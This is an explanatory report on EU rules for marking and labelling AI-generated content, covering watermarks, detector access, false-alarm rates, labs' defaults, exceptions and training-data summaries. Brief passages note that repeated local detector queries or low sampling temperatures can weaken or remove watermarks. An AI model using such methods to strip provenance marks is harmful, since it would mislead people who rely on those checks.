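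AI labs don't yet share a single standard for watermarking text. OpenAI chose textGrain for text even though it uses SynthID for images and audio. Mistral published *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December 2026, the day the grace period for older systems ended. The paper describes a watermark from the same family as Aaronson's proposal. Mistral reports detecting 91–95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a much stricter rate than OpenAI's 1%. Each company chose its own test texts, so these figures don't show which method is better.

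The technology was available well before most companies used it. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark ready for about a year while staff argued over whether to release it (*Watermarking AI output, again* reproduces part of the report). One person told the newspaper that it was "just a matter of pressing a button". OpenAI announced textGrain in October 2026, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents textGrain as a response to the AI Act. The law seems to have changed the company's decision more than any technical advance did.

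A lab can adopt a competitor's method without depending on the competitor. Google has released SynthID-Text as open-source software, and Anthropic runs its version with its own key, so Anthropic can keep using and changing the method whatever Google does. Because the keys differ, a detector with Google's key can't recognise Claude's text, so a shared method doesn't by itself give the public one place to check for watermarks.

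AI labs depend more on one another for image watermarks. OpenAI adopted SynthID through a partnership, and according to Voss, the detector that Google opened worldwide on 7 October 2026 checks content from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Sharing a watermark helps meet the code's interoperability requirement and saves each company from developing its own. But an attack that removes SynthID could affect several companies' images at once.

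Google also has more control over SynthID than any single company has over C2PA. Unlike C2PA's steering members, a company that licenses SynthID has no vote on the technology's design, but it is still responsible under the code if the watermark proves too weak.

Wide adoption could also make Google's method part of the state of the art that Article 50(2) refers to. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival text watermark, already treats SynthID-Text as the state of the art among watermarks of its type. If authorities take the same view, a provider with a weaker method may have to explain why it didn't use Google's free software.

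A provider that prefers its own method can try to show that it works at least as well as other methods. OpenAI, for example, says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tested, including SynthID for text. Rijo notes that OpenAI published no figures for the comparison. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open-source software, which would let other researchers run the comparison.

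## Letting people find out: detection tools, shared lookup and visible labels

People need software to read a hidden mark. Someone who sees an AI-generated picture in a news feed will learn about the mark only if the app checks for it, or if they save the picture, guess which company's system made it and upload it to that company's detector. The Transparency Code requires providers to offer such detectors. It also requires deployers to put visible labels on deep fakes and some published text, so that people can notice the labels without running a check.

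### What the code requires of a detector

Signatories must provide a detector for every kind of mark they use. Under the European Commission's final text, they can publish a specification that lets others build one, release software that people run on their own devices, or offer an online service. With local software, a journalist can check a confidential picture without sending it to an AI company. But an attacker can also run the software thousands of times, editing a picture until the mark disappears. A lab can limit requests to an online service, which is probably one reason why OpenAI and Anthropic check watermarks online.

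Detection must be free, except that a provider with fewer than one million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run and the fee is proportionate to the cost. For example, a start-up with 400,000 users could bill an advertising agency that checks 50,000 pictures a month. Every signatory must still give newspapers, fact-checkers, researchers, universities, civil society groups and regulators unlimited free checks. The code doesn't define heavy use, so each small provider sets its own threshold.

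A file uploaded for checking may contain private information. Signatories must delete the file immediately after the check and may use it only for detection, apart from narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse. They may keep minimal traffic logs for a limited time. The code also encourages them to accept a version of the file that doesn't reveal its meaning.

Users can ask for a digitally signed record of the result. The record covers only the exact file checked and must include a hash of that file, an identifier for the detector and the time. A newspaper could use it to show that it checked a picture before publishing.

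A detector's result must be easy to understand and, where technically feasible, show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. The experts who drafted the code set no numerical test of whether people understand the result and left user studies optional. If a company closes and nobody replaces its detector, the company must give the detector to the authorities so they can still check old content.

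### Who can use the labs' tools

The table shows the main tools that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered in late 2026.

| Tool | What it checks | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Content Checker | Content Credentials that Claude added to files | Anyone, free |
| Anthropic's watermark detector | Text from Claude | Approved organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI's verification page | Images, audio and PDFs from OpenAI's tools | Anyone, free |
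| OpenAI's interface for developers | Images, audio and PDFs from OpenAI's tools | Developers, free up to a usage limit |
| OpenAI's text detector | Text with OpenAI's watermark | Approved research and academic institutions |
| Google's SynthID detector | Content from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia | Open worldwide since 7 October |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets the general public check text. The code allows this because text watermarks are less reliable, but signatories must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need. The experts it lists include regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups.

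Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives almost the same list of eligible organisations. Anthropic also accepts selected businesses that have to check Claude's output for their own compliance.

OpenAI accepts applications only from research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance, how reliable detection is or how people understand its results. Police forces and fact-checkers who want to know whether ChatGPT wrote a supposedly leaked letter don't fit that description. Unless OpenAI gives them access in some other way, its policy is narrower than the code it signed.

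The limits on OpenAI's developer interface raise a similar problem. The code promises newsrooms and fact-checkers unlimited checks, but OpenAI only lets them apply for a higher limit and doesn't guarantee approval.

OpenAI's *Content provenance* shows an image result with separate entries for the Content Credential and the SynthID watermark. The Content Credential entry also gives the issuer, the model and the time of generation. The separate entries follow the code's rule that users should be able to see which mark the detector found.

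A correct detection can still mislead people about how much AI contributed. Anthropic points out that people use Claude to proofread, translate and convert files, so a mark may appear on work whose ideas and wording came from a person. OpenAI likewise warns that a signal doesn't show how much of the content its tools generated. A missing mark is also weak evidence that no AI was used, since content can lose its mark.

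### How often an alarm about text is wrong

The case for limiting text detectors to experts depends largely on how many false alarms the detectors would produce. That number depends on both the false positive rate and how common marked text is among the texts people check.

Take a detector that catches 70% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts carry the mark, it correctly flags 70 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900. About 11% of its alarms are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 carry the mark, it correctly flags 7 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990, so about 59% of its alarms are wrong. The general formula is:

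share of wrong alarms = (1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + bd]

Here b is the share of texts that carry the mark, f is the false positive rate, and d is the share of marked texts that the detector catches.

These are realistic values. In a test across the EU's 24 official languages, OpenAI set the false positive rate at 1% and detected from 42.2% of watermarked texts in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. It then strengthened the watermark for languages with detection rates below 60%, so the lowest figures have since improved.

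| Marked texts per 1,000 | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 1% | 70 | 9 | 11% |
| 10 | 70% | 1% | 7 | 9.9 | 59% |
| 10 | 42% (Romanian, before strengthening) | 1% | 4.2 | 9.9 | 70% |
| 10 | 41% (stricter threshold) | 0.1% | 4.1 | 1.0 | 20% |

The second row supports the restriction. A member of the public who sees "watermark detected" will probably take it as proof, even though a positive result in that setting is more likely to be wrong than right. Running the detector again doesn't help, since the same text and key give the same result.

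The same arithmetic applies to experts, but they can gather more evidence. Suppose 10 of 1,000 authors use the AI system for everything and the rest never use it. If an expert requires alarms on two separate texts by the same author, the detector will flag about 5 of the 10 users and, if its errors are independent, an average of 0.1 of the 990 others. About 2% of the flagged authors would then be non-users.

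The last row of the table shows a less restrictive option, which is to raise the threshold of the detector from the first two rows until only 0.1% of unmarked texts set it off. If the scores follow a bell curve, the detector would catch about 41% of marked texts instead of 70%, but the share of its alarms that are wrong would fall from 59% to 20%. A lab could offer the public this stricter setting and keep the more sensitive one for experts. The public would miss many marked texts, but at present it can't detect any.

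The expert list also includes educational organisations such as universities, the group most likely to cause harm with a false alarm. Under the code, a university could check a student's essay, but the student couldn't run the same check to contest the result. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* objects that only the company with the secret key can run its test, so nobody can confirm the result independently. It adds that AI-assisted editing could lead a detector to flag a passage that a person mostly wrote. OpenAI's narrow policy avoids some of this harm because it gives universities access to study the detector, not to police essays.

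Under the European Commission's text, the restriction is supposed to last only until more reliable and robust text detectors become the state of the art, but the code gives no date or error rate. The labs hold the keys and run most of the tests, so they will supply much of the evidence on when the restriction should end.

### One lookup for many watermarks

Even with full access, a fact-checker has to know which detector to try. IPTC describes fact-checkers and researchers uploading images by hand to each AI provider's system. This is mainly a problem for watermarks, since any C2PA validator can read a Content Credential.

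Since August, signatories have had to publish information on how others can find and connect to their detectors. By 2 February 2027 they must also implement at least one of four solutions that make watermark detection work across providers. None of these solutions may weaken the other watermarks in the content.

The first option is a common query method. Every lab would accept the same kind of request, so a news organisation could build one tool that sends a picture to all of them. Labs could keep their keys and their existing watermarks. But the tool might have to contact dozens of companies about each picture, which would cost money and send a possibly confidential file to all of them.

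Checking each file with many detectors would also produce more false alarms. If 20 detectors each had a false positive rate of 1% and made independent errors, at least one would flag an unmarked file 18% of the time. Image detectors may have much lower error rates, but any tool that combines many detectors needs a stricter threshold for each.

A public signpost avoids most of these queries. It is a second mark that anyone can read, and it identifies the right detector, so the tool contacts only one company. However, a mark that anyone can read is easier to remove or copy. Signposts also work poorly in text, because a short passage barely has room for one watermark.

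The third option is a joint detector run by a consortium of signatories. It would be the simplest for the public, who would need only one website. But it would need shared management and protection for each company's secrets, and a failure could interrupt checks for every member. The code requires the consortium to admit any signatory, including small companies, and to treat members' content alike.

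The fourth option is any other method that works comparably well. This lets engineers use a better method if they find one, but could lead to disputes because the code doesn't specify how authorities should compare a new method with the other three.

Google's detector, which covers content from three companies, is the closest working example of a shared lookup. It resembles the joint detector, but Google alone controls the technology, so it would need neutral rules and open membership to qualify as a consortium's service. Google could perhaps argue that it qualifies under the fourth option instead.

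In May, OpenAI said it aimed to support cross-industry efforts on verification "in the upcoming months". Its verification page still checks only for OpenAI's signals. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says on its help page about marking which of the four options it has chosen.

The shared lookup will be hardest to build for text, because a common tool would have to check both the watermark and whether the person asking counts as an expert. If each lab kept its own approval process, a fact-checker might need separate permission from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral before one query could reach them all. The code doesn't specify how the expert-only rule and the shared lookup should work together.

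The European Commission planned to launch two task forces in September 2026 to help with such questions, one for each section of the code. The group for providers is supposed to make signatories' methods more consistent and advise the AI Office on benchmarks, while the group for deployers is supposed to develop the visible labels.

Neither group appears to have published any results by early December. The separate task force for the GPAI Code is easier to follow. Uuk summarises the AI Office's report on its fourth meeting, in July. The new groups may be working in private, but small providers have little public guidance on which lookup to join, with less than two months until the February deadline.

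### Visible labels

A shared lookup would still help only people who decide to check. For everyone else, the code relies on the visible labels that deployers must add.

The main element of a visual label must be the capital letters "AI". Deployers can choose the size, colour and typeface as long as people can read and recognise the label. It must be noticeable without a click, for example in the top right corner of a picture. On a video, it must appear at the beginning, after any interruption such as an advertising break, and where possible at regular intervals. For text, it can go near the headline.

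The European Commission's rules leave more to judgement than China's, which fix minimum sizes and display times for labels. The Commission requires only that a label stay visible long enough for people to notice it under normal conditions. That suits everything from a phone screen to a billboard, but an inspector can't check compliance just by measuring the label and timing how long it appears.

An audio deep fake must begin with a short spoken disclaimer, in the language of the recording or in English. Deployers can use a recognisable sound instead if they also explain to the public what it means. The task force for deployers is supposed to develop a common European sound.

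The AI Office has designed an icon that anyone can use for free, in three versions: "AI" with the word "generated", "AI" with the word "modified", and "AI" alone. Deployers can use their own label if it meets the same design rules. Organisations without a designer will probably use the official icon, so it may become the usual AI label in Europe.

Providers can make labelling easier by adding a button that puts the label on a new picture or text, though the final code leaves this optional. According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*, users can ask in the prompt for a visible OpenAI watermark. This is less convenient than a button because users have to know about the option and remember to use it. The watermark also may not have "AI" as its main element, which the code requires.

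Some critics object that machine-readable marks leave ordinary readers uninformed. ArentFox Schiff notes that neither a writer nor a reader can see whether a text contains a watermark. Visible labels only partly address this objection, because they cover far less content than the marks. Article 50(4) does not require a label on an AI-written product description or on a private person's fake video, however many people watch it.

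Platforms could close much of this gap by reading the marks and showing labels themselves. The code encourages signatories to help platforms build in detection, but doesn't require platforms to use it. Some platforms seem to want to tell users more. Indicator's *Good news on the AI slop front* reports that TikTok planned to test a control for how much AI-generated content appears in a user's feed, following a similar move by Pinterest. Indicator also cautions that only the most savvy users find such settings, so the default matters more than whether a control exists.

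### How people respond to labels

The most direct evidence on the European icon comes from user tests in several member states. According to the European Commission, the tests examined whether people noticed, recognised and understood different designs, and how the designs affected trust and perceived authenticity. People noticed all the designs, but those with an explicit word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Participants said the wording made it clearer what AI had done.

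The AI Office used this result when it added words to two versions of the icon. But the code requires only the letters "AI". It encourages deployers to say whether the content is generated or modified, but doesn't require it. A deployer can therefore comply by using the kind of label that did worse in the tests. The annex to the code states that the study will be published later but gives no sample size or effect size, so it's hard to tell how much less clear a label with only the letters is.

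The tests provide some evidence that people can understand the icon, but a viewer may understand that a video is synthetic and still believe its claim about a politician. The code describes the label as information about artificial origin, not trustworthiness. Viewers may confuse the two and could dismiss an accurate chart because it carries an AI label.

*We can now track AI generated content* (2026), an article on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, raises this concern about writers who use AI for small jobs such as correcting grammar. It warns that readers will make uninformed snap judgements about anything disclosed as involving AI. The labels "generated" and "modified" may reduce this problem for pictures, but they help less with text, where "modified" could mean a corrected comma or a rewritten argument.

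Viewers who get used to labels on deep fakes may also assume that unlabelled videos are real, even though people who make fakes to deceive others have good reason to leave the label off. The code's summary of the user tests doesn't mention this effect. A useful experiment would show people a mixture of labelled fakes, unlabelled fakes and real videos, and measure whether they judged the whole set more accurately than people who saw no labels.

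The European Commission (2026), in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, presents clear labelling as a requirement in "key cases", a narrower aim than protecting public debate as a whole. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the new rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't by themselves deal with foreign interference or political division. The user tests don't contradict this, because they measured reactions to an icon and didn't test whether people became harder to deceive.

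## Deciding what gets marked: countries, products, customers and exceptions

Detectors can only find marks that a provider has added. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Transparency Code, but they chose different defaults for text. Anthropic adds a watermark to text from supported models wherever it offers Claude. OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 that it would add one for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) get a watermark only if they switch it on.

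The table compares the two companies with Google, using the help pages of Anthropic and OpenAI, Rijo's account of the October announcement, and two sources on Google. One is Information Age, an Australian technology publication, which reports that Google already watermarks most of its AI-generated content. The other is a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*

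| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Watermark | Watermark in ChatGPT and Codex | Watermark on most text |
| Images | Content Credentials in supported files | Content Credentials and SynthID | SynthID on most images |
| Audio | Claude doesn't generate audio | SynthID | SynthID on most audio |
| Region for text | Worldwide | EU | No regional limit mentioned |
| Text through the API | On | Off unless the customer switches it on, worldwide | On |
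| Opt-out for text | None listed | API customers can leave it off; none listed for ChatGPT in the EU | None mentioned |

Google's entry for the API is based on a corrected answer. A developer, citing Article 50(2), asked whether two Gemini models marked their text and was told they didn't. The person who answered later apologised and wrote that text from the API, Google AI Studio and Antigravity does carry SynthID. A business that relied on the first answer might have started building an unnecessary second watermark.

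Meta, Microsoft and Mistral also signed the provider section of the code, and Mistral published its text watermark on 2 December. Signing commits them to marking, but the code doesn't settle whether a company should mark text outside Europe or switch the mark on for API customers, so we can infer little about their defaults from their signatures.

Two entries in the table appear to lack one of the two layers that the code generally requires for images and audio. Anthropic describes Content Credentials for image files but no image watermark. In August, OpenAI's help page listed a watermark for audio but no signed metadata. The grace period may have excused these gaps in older systems until it ended on 2 December.

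### Worldwide or only in the EU

Anthropic wrote on 14 August that it was marking text globally because it lacked "a durable way to scope it by region", and promised to keep evaluating other approaches. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka asked why Anthropic couldn't apply the watermark to EU users alone, since it works while the software picks each word and needs no retraining.

Someone replied to Raschka that Anthropic can't know where a text will end up when Claude writes it. For example, a consultant in New York might ask Claude for a report and email it to a client in Paris. Raschka still found the regulation very strict. OpenAI's rollout has since answered his technical question by showing that a lab can limit a watermark to users in one region, but this doesn't solve the problem of the report sent to Paris.

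*Provenance, Not Proof*, an article from the United Nations University, calls Anthropic's worldwide marking "a choice, not a legal obligation". It suggests that the reason was probably operational, since one version of the product is cheaper to build and test than two. It compares the result to the "Brussels Effect", in which companies apply an EU rule everywhere because complying once is more efficient.

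The law is less clear than that, because the Act also covers foreign providers whose output people use in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU isn't enough on its own to trigger the duty. But this exception applies only to systems that are not on the EU market, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT or Claude, which are both available there.

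Article 50(2) could cover everything such a system produces, or only the output that people in the EU receive. The guidelines require providers to inform everyone exposed to outputs "in scope", whoever used the system, but don't specify whether a text written for an American is in scope. If the article covers all output, an authority could object to OpenAI's regional default, since text from American users regularly reaches European readers. If it covers only output received in the EU, Anthropic does more than the law requires for users outside the EU, though it avoids working out where each text will go.

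Anthropic's default is therefore legally safer. OpenAI's default gives the company, in its words, "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" before the watermark affects everyone. OpenAI has not said whether the watermark will eventually become the worldwide default, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*.

OpenAI describes no regional limit for marking images and audio. According to its provenance announcement, it has added Content Credentials to some images since 2024, well before Article 50 applied. California law gives labs with many users in the state another legal reason to mark images and audio. That law doesn't cover text, so Barnes & Thornburg conclude that it isn't the reason for Claude's text watermark.

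### In the model, in the product or at the customer's request

The Commission lets providers add marks in the underlying model, while the system generates content, or afterwards. Anthropic applies its text watermark at what it calls the model level, so the same mark appears in the chat app, the coding tool and the API, including when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service. Content Credentials depend more on the product, because Claude can attach them only where the platform lets it create files.

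OpenAI decides what to mark by product and customer. Its API option covers only some models, and OpenAI is working with cloud companies to offer the option through their services too. Rijo notes that OpenAI's documents don't list the covered models or the criteria that make ChatGPT or Codex output eligible. So an outsider can't predict whether a given text from a user in the EU should carry the mark.

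The API default is easier to defend than the regional one because the marking duty falls on whoever turns a model into a system, not on the company that supplies the model. For the most powerful models, the guidelines say that marking may be part of the developer's separate duty to reduce systemic risk, which gives the AI Office another possible basis for requesting it.

Suppose a start-up in Lisbon sells a letter-writing app built on OpenAI's API. The start-up is the app's provider, so it must switch on the watermark or find another way to mark longer letters. If nobody there knows about the setting, the app sends out unmarked letters and the start-up is accountable to the regulator. If it had built the app on a recent Claude model, the letters would have carried a watermark without the start-up having to choose one.

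The line between a model and a system is less clear when a company uses an API only in its own work. The guidelines treat the supplier of a ready-made application as its provider even if business customers build it into their existing processes, provided they don't have to modify it. An API that returns plain text from a model looks like a component, but one that runs a complete AI agent looks more like a finished system. For the agent, OpenAI could have the marking duty itself, whatever the customer chose.

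### Models that anyone can download

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its requirements, but Article 50 still applies to them. The European Commission distinguishes these systems from components such as models, whose developers have no marking duty under that article. A lab that publishes only a model's weights can therefore leave out any mark. A company that turns the same model into a public chatbot must mark the chatbot's output, even if it gives the software away.

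The duty can also apply to an organisation that sells nothing. In one example from the guidelines, a public authority becomes a provider by developing a chatbot in-house and putting it into service under its own name. A town council that builds a writing assistant from downloaded weights might therefore have to arrange its own watermark and detector. Google's free text-watermarking software would help with the watermark, but the council would still have to manage the secret key and run the detector.

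Whoever runs a downloaded model also controls the software that picks each word, and can remove a watermark applied at that stage. The Commission's reading makes that party responsible for marking. But marking then depends on thousands of organisations, many with little expertise, and someone who wants unmarked text can run the model without a watermark.

### Older models and sampling settings

Providers had to make older systems comply by 2 December, though no one has to mark output generated before August. Anthropic added watermarks to its older models in stages. An earlier version of its table of supported models showed only one of three kinds of marking for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It also gave 10 November as the completion date for part of the rollout on Amazon's cloud. The later version lists text watermarks for all four models.

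Anthropic still warns that text from six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes "temperature", "top_p" or "top_k" from its default value. These settings control how random the model's word choices are. Top_k restricts the model to a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, and top_p to the smallest group whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. Temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

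A low temperature weakens a watermark because it makes the choice of each token less random. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 0.2, these become about 88% and 12%. In a one-round version of Google's tournament, the expected share of 1s then falls from 62% to about 55%, compared with 50% in unmarked text. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the watermark disappears.

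This can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect any model and Anthropic lists the problem only for these six. Something about how Anthropic added the watermark to them probably contributes, but the company doesn't give a reason. A developer who lowers the temperature to get more consistent answers may weaken the mark without knowing it. Someone who wants to avoid the watermark could deliberately use the same setting as an unofficial opt-out, though it would be unreliable.

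### How the Commission reads the exceptions

Article 50(2) exempts AI systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing, or don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new, which includes correcting grammar, adjusting the format and making small improvements to readability. Editing is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its meaning, style or intent.

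The exception for insubstantial alterations requires a case-by-case assessment of the content's type, format and style, and of whether its meaning has changed. A chatbot has to mark an essay it writes but not one it corrects. Providers therefore have to apply the exceptions to each output rather than decide once for the whole product.

The table compares the guidelines with what Anthropic says about Claude's text watermark.

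| Output | The Commission's reading | Claude's text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected grammar and spelling | Exempt | Affects only the words Claude chooses, often too few to detect |
| Translation | Exempt | Yes |
| Summary | Needs a mark | Yes |
| Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | Needs a mark | Yes |
| Program code, including comments that form part of it | Exempt | Only where the wording can vary, such as in comments |
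| Technical text for a company's internal use | Exempt under three conditions | Yes |

Internal text qualifies for the exception only if it meets three conditions. The output must be strictly technical, it must be intended only for a limited group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations, and the company must have safeguards to keep it from getting out. Maintenance instructions for a factory's own technicians could qualify, but a manual the factory ships to customers would not.

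Translation shows most clearly why Anthropic's practice differs from the guidelines. The Commission asks whether the meaning has changed, and a good translation preserves it. But Anthropic explains that a translation carries a watermark because Claude chooses every word. To follow the Commission's exceptions exactly, the software would have to determine what each user was trying to do and whether the result had the same meaning. It would sometimes get this wrong, especially if one request combined translation with rewriting.

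Reports differ on whether OpenAI will watermark code. Bonk (2026) is headlined *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, while Rijo describes the plan as covering text from ChatGPT and Codex. Codex is a coding tool, but it also writes explanations, which the guidelines' exemption for code doesn't necessarily cover.

Pictures raise the same difficulty. The Commission exempts removing dust spots, blurring faces and converting black-and-white pictures to colour. It requires a mark if removing an object or person changes the picture's meaning. It also exempts deleting a background, though a politician photographed at a rally could look quite different without the crowd. An engineer can measure how many pixels an edit changes, but can't tell from that number whether the edit changes the meaning.

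The guidelines don't forbid marks on exempt output, so labs can mark more than the law requires. They also have an incentive to do so, because they could be fined for leaving a summary unmarked, while marking a translation unnecessarily leads mainly to complaints from users.

The European Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July, but they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The page that now hosts them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted and offers translations. The labs probably had to choose their August defaults before the guidelines were formally adopted.

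### Businesses that build on a model

Both labs leave the legal assessment to their customers. Anthropic tells businesses to assess independently what Article 50 requires of their products. In its guidance, OpenAI tells customers that they are responsible for their own compliance, though it adds that its image and audio marks are easy to carry forward "without additional investment". This division of responsibility matches the Commission's view that a provider stays responsible for a mark it gets from a supplier.

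Anthropic's default is more convenient for businesses whose products must be marked, while OpenAI's is more convenient for those whose products are exempt. For example, a translation agency that uses Claude will deliver marked documents even though the guidelines exempt them, and Anthropic lists no way to switch the watermark off. A client with access to the detector who checked a translated contract would learn that Claude was involved, but might wrongly conclude that Claude had drafted the original.

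A business that relies on a lab's watermark also depends on the lab's detector. The European Commission says a provider that uses someone else's detector must ensure that the detector meets the legal requirements. The Lisbon start-up can't give its own users access to OpenAI's text detector, because OpenAI decides who gets access. The start-up's best defence is probably that the code currently permits restricted access for text, but as a small customer it has little influence over when that changes.

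The rules also apply to companies that only use the tools, as The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* points out. Barnes & Thornburg warns these companies that an invisible watermark doesn't replace their own review and disclosure process.

### Writers whose own words pass through an AI system

In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* described how press releases written by people could end up with an AI signature when communications teams use Claude to clean up, translate or format them. The law firm ArentFox Schiff considers a novelist who writes every word and then uses AI to review and edit the text, and says it doesn't know whether the detection evidence would reliably reflect what happened.

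Anthropic replied that light proofreading leaves little for the watermark to attach to, and a simple calculation supports this. If Claude changes 30 tokens in a 600-token press release, and each changed token has a 55% chance of a 1 in the one-round scheme, the proofread version would average 301.5 ones. Unmarked text would average 300, with a standard deviation of about 12, so no detector could reliably tell the two apart.

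If Claude translated the same press release, it would choose all 600 tokens and produce about 330 ones. That is roughly 2.4 standard deviations above chance, just past the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. A real watermark with many rounds would usually give a stronger signal. Anthropic's reply is therefore convincing for proofreading, but it doesn't help a press officer who wrote the original in French and used Claude to translate it into English.

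Heavier editing falls between these cases. UNU notes that if someone asks Claude to restructure a document, Claude rewrites the text token by token, so the mark can appear even though every idea came from a person. A Content Credential could also appear on a person's own drawing even if Claude only converted it to another format.

ArentFox Schiff advises writers to find out whether their tools mark edited text and whether they can opt out, and to document how they used AI. This advice is sensible, but it puts the work on people who may only have wanted their punctuation checked. A writer who wants to limit the mark could ask the tool for a list of corrections and make them by hand.

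### People outside the EU

UNU observes that the AI Act does not require Anthropic to mark an answer for a user in Singapore or Brazil. Those countries' governments had no vote on the rule, and their users can avoid the mark only by choosing another model or an unusual setting. The effect on privacy is probably small, since Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing that identifies the user, the organisation or the conversation.

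Access to the detector is a stronger ground for complaint. Anthropic's list of eligible organisations includes civil society groups only if they are in the EU. A Brazilian rights group could therefore have its own reports marked but be unable to test anyone else's. The list also leaves unclear whether police forces outside the EU are eligible. If they are, they could use a detector their own legislatures never considered.

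OpenAI's default spares people outside the EU these problems but makes the marks less useful to people inside it. Someone outside the EU could use ChatGPT to write a false news story for European readers, and the text would carry no watermark, while text that a European student generated for homework might carry one.

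## Turning documentation duties into forms: model documentation and training-data summaries

The AI Act requires companies to document their general-purpose AI models, including the data used to train them. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the consolidated text, lists four duties for providers of these models. They must keep technical documentation for authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

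Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risks, but they must still publish the training-data summary.

The documentation duties became forms in two ways. The voluntary GPAI Code, written by independent experts, includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the information for authorities and for companies building on the model, and marks who should receive each item. A provider that doesn't sign the Code can use its own format if it can show that the result is adequate. Providers have no such choice for the public summary of training data, because Article 53 requires them to follow a template from the AI Office.

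### Who may see the model documentation

The form is based on two annexes to the Act, which set the minimum contents. The table shows what each audience is entitled to under the Act.

| Field | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | No |
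| Training methods and main design choices | Yes | No | No |
| Training data | Type, origin, curation, amount and method of selection | Type, origin and curation, where applicable | Separate summary |
| Computing power used for training | Yes | No | No |
| Energy consumption | Known or estimated | No | No |

A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model can therefore find out roughly what kind of data the model was trained on, but it has no right to know how much electricity the training used.

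Some of these fields are less exact than they look. Engineers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. But labs might differ on whether to count failed runs and experiments as well as the final training run. Energy figures also depend on whether the lab counts cooling. Article 53 lets the Commission set measurement methods for both fields so that the figures are comparable and verifiable.

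Authorities must keep what they receive confidential, so outsiders can't tell how well labs complete the Model Documentation Form. Of these documents, outsiders can check only the public training-data summary.

### What the public template asks for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) came out on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply to new models. The template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. The table lists its main fields alongside the answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the day before the model went on sale in the EU.

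| Field | What the template requires | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three size bands for each type of content | Top band for text, images, audio and video |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; general description of the rest | Text from Common Crawl; the rest by category |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and type of content | Neither yes nor no; OpenAI added a box marked "Other" |
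| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Data from partners across "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Crawling | Crawler's name, purpose and behaviour; dates; types of site | GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Web domains | List of the top 10%, ranked by amount of content scraped | Categories of site, with no names |
| User data | Yes or no, and which services | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
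| Synthetic data | Names of models on the market; information about others | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialised models |
| Copyright opt-outs | Measures taken to respect them | GPTBot follows robots.txt, the file in which a site tells crawlers what they may collect |

Several answers leave questions open. One names only GPTBot and gives a date of 2013, but OpenAI was founded in 2015, so it can't have run a crawler in 2013. The date may refer to older material that someone else collected, or to the age of the pages.

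In the user-data section, OpenAI answered "no" to whether it trained on interactions with GPT-6 Astra and "yes" to whether it used data from its other products, which it says include ChatGPT. Presumably nobody had used the model yet, so conversations with older models counted under the second question. Someone who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI hadn't trained on any chats.

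The rule on public datasets allows a more precise check. A dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used for training. At most 33 datasets of any one type can pass that threshold, so the list can't become very long. A lab can avoid naming any dataset of a type only if it used at least 34 of them. OpenAI ticked public datasets for text, images, video and audio but named only a source of text. Either it used at least 34 public datasets for each of the other three types, or its list is incomplete.

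### The rule on naming web domains

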